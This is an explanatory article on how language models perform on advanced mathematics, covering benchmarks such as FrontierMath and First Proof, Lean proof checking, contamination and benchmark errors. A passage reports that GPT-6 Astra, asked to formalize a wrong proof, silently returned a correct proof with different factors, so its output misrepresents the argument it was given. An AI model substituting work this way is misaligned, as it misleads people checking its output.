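# Language models on advanced mathematics, and unseen problems as a test of intelligence

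## The claim about undergraduate and advanced mathematics, and what makes a problem unseen

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since 2023, researchers have asked how well language models do mathematics beyond the undergraduate level, and whether solving unseen problems shows intelligence. A problem is unseen if its solution was not in the model's training data and nobody can look it up.

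Language models were usually said to be good at undergraduate mathematics and poor beyond it. That held until 2025, but in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open question in mathematics. Whether unseen problems are a good test of intelligence is still disputed, and the answer bears on the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A model that proves hard theorems may have a general ability, or it may have a skill that, as Understanding AI suggests, does not reach very far beyond mathematics and coding.

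The old answer rested on decent evidence. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) assembled 709 prompts, from school algebra to exercises in first-year graduate textbooks, and had experts rate the replies from 1 to 5. They tried GPT-4 on 170 of the prompts and found it usable for undergraduate mathematics, but it failed at graduate level. In late 2024, *Science* still reported, in an article that Picciano excerpts on a university blog, that AI had had little effect on research mathematics and that leading models answered fewer than 2% of the questions on FrontierMath, a test that 60 mathematicians helped write.

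Later developments came quickly. The olympiad results in this timeline come from The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, and the last three entries come from Understanding AI.

- 2021: Researchers publish MATH, a test of short-answer competition problems.
- 2023: GPT-4 fails at graduate-level exercises.
- 2024: Specialised systems reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.
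- 2025: Language models reach gold-medal standard there.
- January 2026: AI resolves a minor open problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.
- May 2026: An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- September 2026: OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow.
- November 2026: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis.

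This does not mean that models are better than people at every part of mathematics. In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that they could not be, because they work so fast that they would then have produced a flood of results. That argument is weaker now. In October, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day, though it withdrew three the next day over a sign error.

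### Levels of mathematics

Words such as "undergraduate" and "research level" are easier to grasp from examples.

| Level | Sample question |
|---|---|
| School | Show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. |
| Olympiad | Show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. |
| Undergraduate | Let A be a real symmetric matrix. Show that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. |
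| Graduate | Let A and B be compact sets in a topological vector space. Show that the set A + B of all sums a + b is compact. |
| Research | Is there a Hadamard matrix of size 4k for every whole number k ≥ 1? |

The school question needs only factoring, since the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The undergraduate question needs the linear algebra fact that, for a symmetric matrix A, the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of its entries.

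The olympiad and graduate questions differ in kind. Anyone who has learned fractions can understand the olympiad question, which opened the first International Mathematical Olympiad in 1959. Solving it takes a little ingenuity: noticing that three times the denominator minus twice the numerator is always 1, so no number larger than 1 can divide both. The graduate question requires almost no ingenuity but a good deal of theory. A reader cannot begin without knowing what a topological vector space is (a space in which one can add and scale vectors and in which nearness makes sense) and what compactness is (a generalisation of being closed and bounded). A reader who knows the theory can write the proof in two lines, since the pairs (a, b) form a compact set and addition, being continuous, preserves compactness.

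The table therefore does not rank problems from easy to hard. Frieder and colleagues rated olympiad problems as harder than undergraduate and graduate exercises. The graduate question in the table comes from their collection, and in January 2023 ChatGPT declared the statement false. ChatGPT's counterexample was two line segments whose sum is a filled square, but a filled square is compact. The reply scored 2 out of 5. One might have expected this question to be easier for a machine than the olympiad problem, since textbooks supply theory and the training data of language models contain a great deal of textbook material. Olympiad success did not settle much about research either. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* observes that the medal-winning results of 2025 concerned puzzles with known answers.

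Research-level mathematics means problems of the kind professional mathematicians work on, whether or not anyone has solved them. An open problem is one that nobody is known to have solved. Some open problems are simple to state. For example, a Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians have found such arrays with 4k rows for every k up to 166, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements, lists k = 167 as the first open case. It also includes a conjecture of Hartshorne's about vector bundles that takes most of a graduate course just to understand.

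### Reasoning models and agents

A plain language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time, predicting each fragment from everything before it. A reasoning model starts as the same kind of network. Developers then give it large numbers of problems, let it write out long attempts, score the results, and adjust the network to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and mathematics suits it because a program can often do the scoring. After this training, the model writes pages of trial working before it answers, and it may abandon an approach and return to an earlier step.

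An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a proof checker. An ordinary program passes the model's output to a tool and returns the result to the model. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes an early example, FunSearch, which keeps a pool of short programs that construct mathematical objects. The model rewrites these programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the better ones go back into the pool. FunSearch found larger cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) than any known before. But the method needs a score to improve, and a half-finished proof has no obvious score.

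For proofs, the simplest loop uses a second model as critic. Liam Price, a hobbyist featured in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) for his work on Erdős's problems, did this by hand. He had one chat write a solution and a fresh chat look for mistakes in it, and continued until the solution seemed to hold. Companies automate the same routine. But a critic that works in ordinary prose can miss serious errors. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind agent with such a critic on 700 of Erdős's problems (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The critic passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed.

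Newer models are better critics, but a figure like that explains why a checker that does not depend on a model's judgement is appealing. The January 2026 result on Erdős's problem 728 used such a checker. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, together produced a proof in the language Lean, and Sothanaphan (2026) then translated it back into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

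### What Lean checks and what people must check

Lean is a programming language in which one can write proofs that software checks step by step. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013. In Lean, a mathematical statement serves as a type, and a proof is a program of that type. De Moura's *Lean* gives the example of proving that the square of an odd number is odd. One starts from a number of the form 2k + 1 and supplies the number 2k² + 2k, and the software confirms that the square is twice this number plus one. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof however elaborate the tools that generated it, so only the kernel needs to be trustworthy.

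Formalization, the translation of a statement or proof into such a language, used to be slow. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to The Indian Express. By September 2026, nobody needed to write Lean code by hand any more because AI would generate it, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean*.

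The kernel checks that each step of a proof follows, but it cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference explains. The manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends a stricter procedure for both. A trusted person writes the statement separately, and a tool then uses several independently written kernels to confirm that the proof proves exactly that statement. This still relies on the kernels not all sharing a bug and on the person writing the statement correctly, which is where errors have occurred in practice.

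The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes the simplest way to go wrong: it is easy to write some complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove it. Most real cases are more innocent. In November 2025 Aristotle proved Erdős's problem 124 in Lean within hours. In Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for somebody to confirm that the formal statement was right. Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that the omission made the problem a consequence of a known result. The proof was valid but did not solve the problem people cared about. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have so far repaired 291 statements that failed to capture the intended mathematics. For the Riemann hypothesis the danger was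 small, since the proved statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), was identical to one already in Lean's mathematical library.

A Lean proof of a theorem also does not show that a proof of it written in English is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the school question above, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and told it to translate that argument into Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors, which established the theorem but did not fix the original text. They found milder mismatches between the English and the Lean in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release, where one estimate in the paper is stronger than its nearest Lean counterpart. They do not conclude that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves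 the theorem.

### How unseen is an unseen problem?

A model may produce a correct proof from memory. This can happen when the test problem or its solution is in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Most published tests are eventually contaminated because people post solutions online. A model can also find the answer in the literature, guess it, or get there through hints from the user. Some problems allow fewer of these shortcuts than others.

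The weakest case of an unseen problem is a known problem with changed numbers. If the polynomial in the school question is changed to x³ − 3x² + 4, the same method gives (x − 2)²(x + 1). A model that has stored only the old answer will fail, but one that has stored the worked solution needs to do little more than substitute the new numbers. Searching for the original problem also works, as does guessing if the answer is a number, and the familiar wording is a hint.

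A new exercise of a known type, such as a question from this year's olympiad, is a better test. If the model's training ended before the contest, the model cannot have stored the solution. It may have stored the solution to a similar problem, though, and if it has web access it may find solutions that contestants posted the same evening. Guessing remains a serious problem wherever the test asks for a single answer. In a Lean Zulip (2025) discussion, Buzzard relays Daniel Litt's point that guessing a number can be much easier than proving the guess correct. Requiring a proof removes this shortcut, but it doesn't stop people from helping the model by giving it hints or by running it ten times and submitting the best attempt.

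If a problem is unpublished and its author has solved it but kept the solution private, a model can neither recall the finished solution nor look it up. First Proof, an experiment of February 2026, used such problems. The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that each participating mathematician contributed a question from research not yet in print. The published literature may still contain most of what a solution needs. The question's existence is also a hint, because somebody has chosen a statement that is true, or at least decidable, and within reach of existing methods.

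A problem that is really open lacks even that assurance, and it has no answer to leak. Feng and colleagues point out that "open" on Thomas Bloom's Erdős website means roughly that at least one mathematician searched for a published solution and did not find one. Of the 63 technically correct answers in their experiment, 50 solved a misreading or a defective version of the question. Among the remaining 13, five were references to solutions already in print and four reproduced results that graders later found in the literature. The model's working showed no sign of copying in those four cases, but the model might have absorbed the arguments in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Price and a friend, Kevin Barreto, also took a solved problem to be open. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto announced an AI solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025, and within hours another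 user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

Guessing helps little with open problems, because they require a proof or a counterexample that others can check. Hints matter more than before. Price and Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they prompted it as if the problem were easier. According to Quanta Magazine, Ernest Ryu spent about 12 hours over three days checking ChatGPT's faulty proofs about an optimisation method and feeding the correct pieces back to it before getting a simplified version of the theorem. Ryu did much of the selection himself.

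The better known a problem is, the less likely a model is to solve it by finding the answer in the literature. Feng and colleagues say the problems their agent resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. That explanation isn't plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which is the subject of hundreds of papers and books. If a model solved a problem that famous, the most important shortcut to check for would be human help.

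## Questions with one checkable answer, from textbooks to research

Most published scores for language models in mathematics come from tests in which every question has one answer, usually a number or an expression, and a program marks the answers. FrontierMath, built by the research group Epoch AI, works this way. Leading models answered fewer than 2% of its questions in late 2024. The model reasons in writing, can run Python code, and then submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A program runs the function and checks the result. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong or missing answer earns 0.

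Since nobody has to read the working, a small team can test dozens of models on hundreds of questions. But checking only the answer doesn't show how the model got it. For example, there are 2,504,730,781,961 ways to cover a strip 2 squares high and 60 squares long with dominoes, and finding that number is much easier than any question in FrontierMath. A mathematician would notice that every covering ends either in one upright domino or in two flat ones, so the count for each length is the sum of the counts for the two lengths before it. Another solver could have a computer count the coverings of very short strips, get 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, recognise the Fibonacci numbers, and look up the sixtieth term of that list. Both would be marked correct, although the second solver wouldn't know why the answer is right.

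FrontierMath uses answers that are typically big integers or complicated exact expressions, so that a random guess scores close to zero. A solver can still make an educated guess from a pattern, and patterns can mislead. If one marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, the greatest number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. A solver who assumed that the doubling continued would answer 32 and be marked wrong. When a pattern does hold, though, a solver who relies on it scores the same as one who has a proof.

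The format also leaves out much of what mathematicians do. Research usually ends in a theorem rather than a number. To use a theorem in such a test, an author has to find a consequence of it that a computer can mark. The model then has to work out that consequence but doesn't have to prove the theorem.

### From school arithmetic to undergraduate courses

The first tests of this kind were easy by present standards. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes an OpenAI test of school word problems from about 2021. Children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, and OpenAI's researchers were delighted when their model scored 55%. By 2023 the test was easy for the company's best model.

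Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH in 2021 and meant it to stay difficult for longer. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each with a short final answer and a written solution. The largest models of the time solved about 3% to 7% of them. A year later Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, solved about half. It also solved nearly a third of a set of more than 200 undergraduate-level science problems drawn from MIT course materials. On both sets, Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer.

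Language models' reputation for handling undergraduate mathematics grew out of tests like these. A score of one third is far from mastery, but course problems have standard methods and short answers, and later models improved on them quickly. By November 2024, MATH no longer separated the leading models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. High scores on such a test did not mean that a model could write the proofs expected of an undergraduate, because the marking program did not check proofs.

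### What is in FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath that same month as a replacement that would be harder to solve completely. More than 60 mathematicians wrote and checked the original 300 problems, all previously unpublished. Epoch sorted these into three tiers and added 50 harder problems as Tier 4 in 2025.

| Tier | Approximate level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, with more advanced tools allowed |
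| 2 | Later years of graduate study |
| 3 | Exploratory problems that a doctoral student might meet early on |
| 4 | Research, mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers |

To write a Tier 4 problem, an author typically spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field and then turned the result into one question with a checkable answer. Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest ones several days. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, reports that about 40 strong undergraduates and experts at an MIT competition averaged 19% on 23 problems from the first three tiers and together solved 35%. This is a rough human baseline, since the competitors had a time limit and few people know all the fields the test covers.

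Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, ten from the first three tiers and two from Tier 4, and bases its scores on the others. Because those are private, Epoch allows models to search the web where the testing setup offers it. As in First Proof, each problem has a solution that its author has not published, but here the author has also made sure the result fits into a short piece of code.

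### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the original 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch planned to withhold. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have told them more. Digital Applied reports that OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders have no way to check whether it complied.

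The held-out problems make a partial check possible. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do clearly better on the problems whose solutions the company holds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from early 2026:

| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
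| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The gap in Tiers 1–3 favours the problems that were not held out, as one would expect if access had helped, while the gap in Tier 4 favours the held-out problems. Epoch found neither statistically significant. The samples are small, with only 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, so the comparison could reveal wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a modest advantage. For Tiers 1–3, OpenAI also had the wording of every private problem, including those whose solutions it lacked. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, had a similar result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out 20.

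In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest scores on FrontierMath. Epoch's contract forbids it to share the questions and answers with anyone but OpenAI unless OpenAI agrees in writing, so a competitor's top scores are better evidence that the results do not depend on leaked solutions.

### Scores until early 2026, and what repeated attempts add

Scores began to rise from under 2% almost immediately. In December 2024 OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, one of the early reasoning models. Epoch did not run that evaluation, and its own figures for OpenAI's models differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons: OpenAI may have used better software around the model or let it run for longer before answering, and OpenAI tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

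The way a test is run can move a score by several points. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath under Epoch's original limit on how much text a model could process, and 29% when Epoch multiplied the limit by ten. When Epoch tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 problems counted as wrong because the connection to Google's servers kept failing. A difference of two or three points between models on a FrontierMath chart may mean very little.

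A more important choice is how many attempts to count. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. In October 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch ran GPT-5 on the private problems of Tiers 1–3 32 times to see how far apart the two are. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the results:

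| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts helped less than the one before. Burnham then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. GPT-5 might still be able to solve them. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, so 132 failures in a row would be likely.

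Which score matters depends on what the user can check. Someone with a new numerical question has no answer key, and if 32 attempts produce several different answers, they may have no way to pick out the correct one, so pass@1 is the better guide. If a program can recognise a correct solution, as Lean can with a formal proof, the user can run the model until an attempt passes, using only more computing. A model that usually fails on a single attempt can therefore be very useful with such a program, even if it is of little use without one.

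Burnham also combined the GPT-5 runs with Epoch's other runs, for a total of 127 runs of models from several companies. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Most of the successes overlapped. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other system did. Burnham's explanation is that some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results from the literature. He estimated that all these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems even if they were run endlessly. After allowing 10% for errors in the test, he estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models' reach.

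Scores on Tier 4 started lower and rose faster. According to 量子位, the best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, and all runs together had solved three problems, with the help of correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. The scores for the next two models below come from Epoch and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*, which also reports the January score. All these scores are from the first version of the test.

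| When | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| By the end of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |

Some mathematicians read GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions. Most liked them, though a few complained that parts of the explanations were imprecise, a flaw the marking program would not have detected. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Using an existing paper this way is legitimate in research, but the shortcut makes the problem a weaker test of whether a model can produce new mathematics than its author believed.

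### The faulty answers, and version 2

All of these scores came from a test with serious mistakes in it. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. A few more emerged in January 2026. When Epoch fixed a faulty marking program for one Tier 4 problem, it found that five OpenAI models or settings that had scored nothing on the problem had answered it correctly. One of the public problems was misstated, and several models had been giving the correct answer, a twelve-digit number, to the question as printed.

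OpenAI then found more errors than it had expected while testing its own models, according to 量子位, and Epoch began an audit. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, looked for suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was higher. Epoch released version 2 on June 12, 2026, with these changes:

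| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

So 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, had been faulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. For example, a slip at the end of a long calculation makes the official answer wrong, so every model that gets the calculation right loses the point. Human reviewers had missed most of these errors. Checking an answer properly requires solving the problem, which typically takes a specialist hours.

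On the corrected test, the models ranked in much the same order, but all their scores rose. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 in version 1 and 72.5% in version 2, and attributes most of that rise to the corrections.

A rise this large is probably about the most that the corrections could explain. Version 1 had 48 private Tier 4 problems, so 35.4% means that GPT-5.5 solved 17. Version 2 has 41. If Epoch removed only problems that the model had failed, those 17 successes would now give a score of 41%. If the model also solved all twelve corrected problems, having failed them all before, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. A perfect record on the corrected problems is possible but unlikely for a model that misses more than a quarter of the tier, so some of the rise probably came from a different setting or a luckier run. The faulty answers clearly made the model's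 score much too low, but "the same model, nearly doubled" overstates their effect.

The errors may also partly explain the results of Burnham's experiment. He found that no model had ever solved about 43% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3, and he took this mostly as a limit on the models. The audit later found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers (also about 43%). The match may be partly a coincidence. Epoch has not published which of the faulty problems models had been credited with solving, and a model can sometimes give the intended answer even when the wording is faulty. But if most of the faults did keep models from getting credit, then by October 2025 models had solved nearly every sound problem in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and repeated attempts stopped helping because few sound problems were left to solve. Some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times each may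 have had wrong answers on file.

### From 38% to saturation

Claude Fable 5 led the corrected test at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* contrasts this with Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model that scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of the year. The two scores come from different versions of the test, so the corrections explain part of the gap, but not most of it. A score below 10% means at most four problems out of 48. Even with credit for all twelve corrected problems, Opus 4.5 would reach only 39%, less than half of Fable 5's score a few months later.

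In September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on Tier 4. 量子位 reports the score as 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. The same article puts Fable 5's score at 90.2%, while Epoch reported 88%, a difference of one problem.

GPT-6 Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. At least one model had now solved each problem in at least one run. This is a pass@k result pooled across many models, so no single run had to solve every problem. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that last problem, said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution was close to his own. At least some earlier attempts on hard problems had therefore shown the format's main weakness, which the domino example illustrates. Pantone's comparison covers only one problem, and authors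 have not published similar assessments of solutions to the other 40.

A nearly perfect score on Tier 4 does not mean that a model can solve whatever research mathematicians give it. At about the same time, Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open Erdős problems that an expert had picked for their importance, and it solved two (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). That test is harder in several ways. Nobody knew the solutions, whereas a professor could write a Tier 4 problem and its solution in a few weeks. The model also had to write a full proof in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem.

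### Other research-level sets

FrontierMath is the best documented of these tests, but several others appeared as its scores climbed. Riemann-Bench has 25 problems, and in April 2026 every model scored below 10% on it, which means two problems at most. GPT-5.4 Pro had by then solved more than a third of FrontierMath's Tier 4, even with the faulty answers counted against it, so "research-level" evidently covers a wide range of difficulty. Each Riemann-Bench problem is worth four percentage points, so a single new solution would noticeably raise a model's score. The April scores also predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to how the current models would do.

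Benchmarks in Leipzig has 100 questions. Soohak has 439 and includes a group of deliberately ill-posed questions, for example ones where a condition is missing or contradicts another. A model does well on these only if it detects the flaw. Ordinary answer-only tests discourage this habit, since a model loses nothing by always submitting a number. FrontierMath also contained ill-posed questions, by accident, and until the audit a model would have earned no credit for detecting their flaws.

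### Why the predictions were wrong

When FrontierMath came out, Terence Tao looked at some of its research-level problems, called them extremely difficult and thought AI might not solve them for several years. Epoch suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades, but models had solved all of them within 14 months of the tier's launch.

Forecasters with much more recent evidence were also too cautious. At one point in 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* thought the most likely year-end score was between 60% and 70%, and gave a score of 90% or more about a 4% chance. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto who follows the subject closely, said in January 2026 that models were roughly at the level of a contest problem. Alberto writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math*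 that this judgement was obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

The faulty answers explain a little of this. Even a perfect mathematician would have lost many points on version 1, so to anyone extrapolating from it, progress seemed to be slowing when the models were running out of sound problems. But errors in two-fifths of the problems cannot turn a high score into one below 2%, so the models really were bad at these problems in November 2024.

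The way the experts judged difficulty is another part of the explanation. A problem that takes a professor several days may need a new idea, or it may need a rare combination of known results followed by a long calculation. People find both kinds hard, but the second is easier for a language model than it looks, because the model has read far more of the literature than any one person and can write and run code. The problems that only the web-searching ChatGPT Agent solved, the preprint from 2011, and the numerical shortcuts that Pantone described all suggest this. The problem writers had tried to prevent guessing, but they could not foresee every way around the intended argument.

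The largest factor was probably the arrival of reasoning models. The people who called the problems out of reach in November 2024 had seen models that answered fairly directly. A month later OpenAI reported about 25% with o3, a reasoning model. Automatic marking made FrontierMath cheap to run, and it also made similar problems, which any company could write, good material for reinforcement learning. The gains were real, because the models still had to solve private problems that they had not trained on, but scores rose fastest in the form of mathematics that was easiest to practise.

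Some people did expect it. Burnham thought FrontierMath would probably saturate within two years, and might do so sooner. In 2025, Epoch projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026, and Fable 5 passed 70% in June, though on the corrected version. These forecasts were based on the trend in scores, while the more pessimistic ones were based on how hard the problems seemed to people.

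By May 2026 Burnham had given up on the format. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises his argument that designers of a new reasoning test have to abandon at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who are better than the models. For mathematics, the obvious one to abandon is easy grading. Mathematicians then have to read what the model has written and decide whether it is a proof.

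## Written proofs marked by mathematicians

On FrontierMath, a model can guess or compute its way past steps that it would have to justify in a proof. A test of proofs can also include questions with no short answer, such as whether every object of some kind has a certain property. Such tests are closer to research than tests marked by a program, but they are also much more expensive. Only people who know the field can mark a research-level proof, and they may need days and sometimes disagree. The tests usually have ten problems or fewer, so one proof can move a score by ten percentage points.

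*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes IMProofBench, a private set of research-level problems from 2025. To save labour, the set includes subquestions that a program can mark, but experts still have to read the proofs.

### From GHOSTS to olympiad gold

The claim that language models fail at graduate-level mathematics goes back to answers that mathematicians marked by hand. Frieder and colleagues published the first systematic study of such answers in 2023. Their collection, GHOSTS, contained exercises from graduate textbooks, proofs with a gap to fill, olympiad problems, integrals, questions from MATH, and tasks one might give a search engine, such as naming a theorem from its description. A reply scored 5 if it was completely correct, 3 if it was partly correct, 2 if it showed understanding of the question but was entirely wrong, and 1 if it showed no understanding.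 On the 170 prompts given to both models, ChatGPT averaged about 3.2 and GPT-4 a little over 4. These averages overstate the models' ability, since recalling a definition counts as much as proving a theorem.

In a December 2024 blog post, *Can AI do maths yet?*, Kevin Buzzard wrote that he was surprised by the 25% score OpenAI had just reported on FrontierMath. But he pointed out that FrontierMath problems require numerical answers, while mathematicians mostly want proofs, and he still saw a large gap between undergraduate-level work and original ideas.

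The first careful marking of reasoning models' proofs supported him. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest, when the solutions could hardly have entered any training data. People with olympiad experience marked each proof out of 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 10 of the 42 points, and every other model earned less than 5%. The models often called a crucial step obvious, or checked a few small cases and assumed the pattern continued. Language models asked to mark the same proofs gave scores that were far too high.

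In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs independently. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its system was a general-purpose reasoning model, so it was not built for olympiads. The spring contest had different problems, but that can't account for the rise from 10 points to 35.

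Both systems got full marks on the first five problems and missed the sixth, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square empty in each row and each column. If the empty squares run along the diagonal, the grid needs 4,048 tiles. Another arrangement needs only 2,112, and the hard part is proving that no arrangement needs fewer. Only six of about 630 human contestants solved the problem.

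### First Proof's unpublished problems

A gold medal did not resolve Buzzard's doubt about original research. First Proof used questions that Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians had come across in their own research and had solved but not yet published. They wanted to tell whether a model had solved a problem or found an existing solution, which is difficult now that models search the literature so well. They did not use open problems because those may be out of reach for everyone, so a failure would mean little.

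They chose ten questions from about 20 candidates, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. The limit was a concession to the AI systems of the time, so most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate steps toward a larger theorem. Many were not important enough to publish separately. Even so, a typical mathematician may come up with only a few suitable questions a year.

The proof for question 1 was not entirely secret, because its author, Martin Hairer, had kept a short sketch of it on his homepage for some time. ChatGPT cited the sketch as if it contained a detailed proof.

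Before publishing the questions in February 2026, the organizers tried them on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, without follow-up prompts. The best answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct. For question 10, on a method for solving large systems of equations, Tamara Kolda judged the AI's solution to be faster than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an older paper that the AI had not cited.

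Most of the other attempts went wrong in ways that a marking program could not have diagnosed:

- Question 2 asks for one function that works for every member of a certain family. Some attempts chose a new function for each member, which is a much easier, known result. The difference resembles that between "every number has a larger one", which is true, and "some number is larger than all others", which is false.
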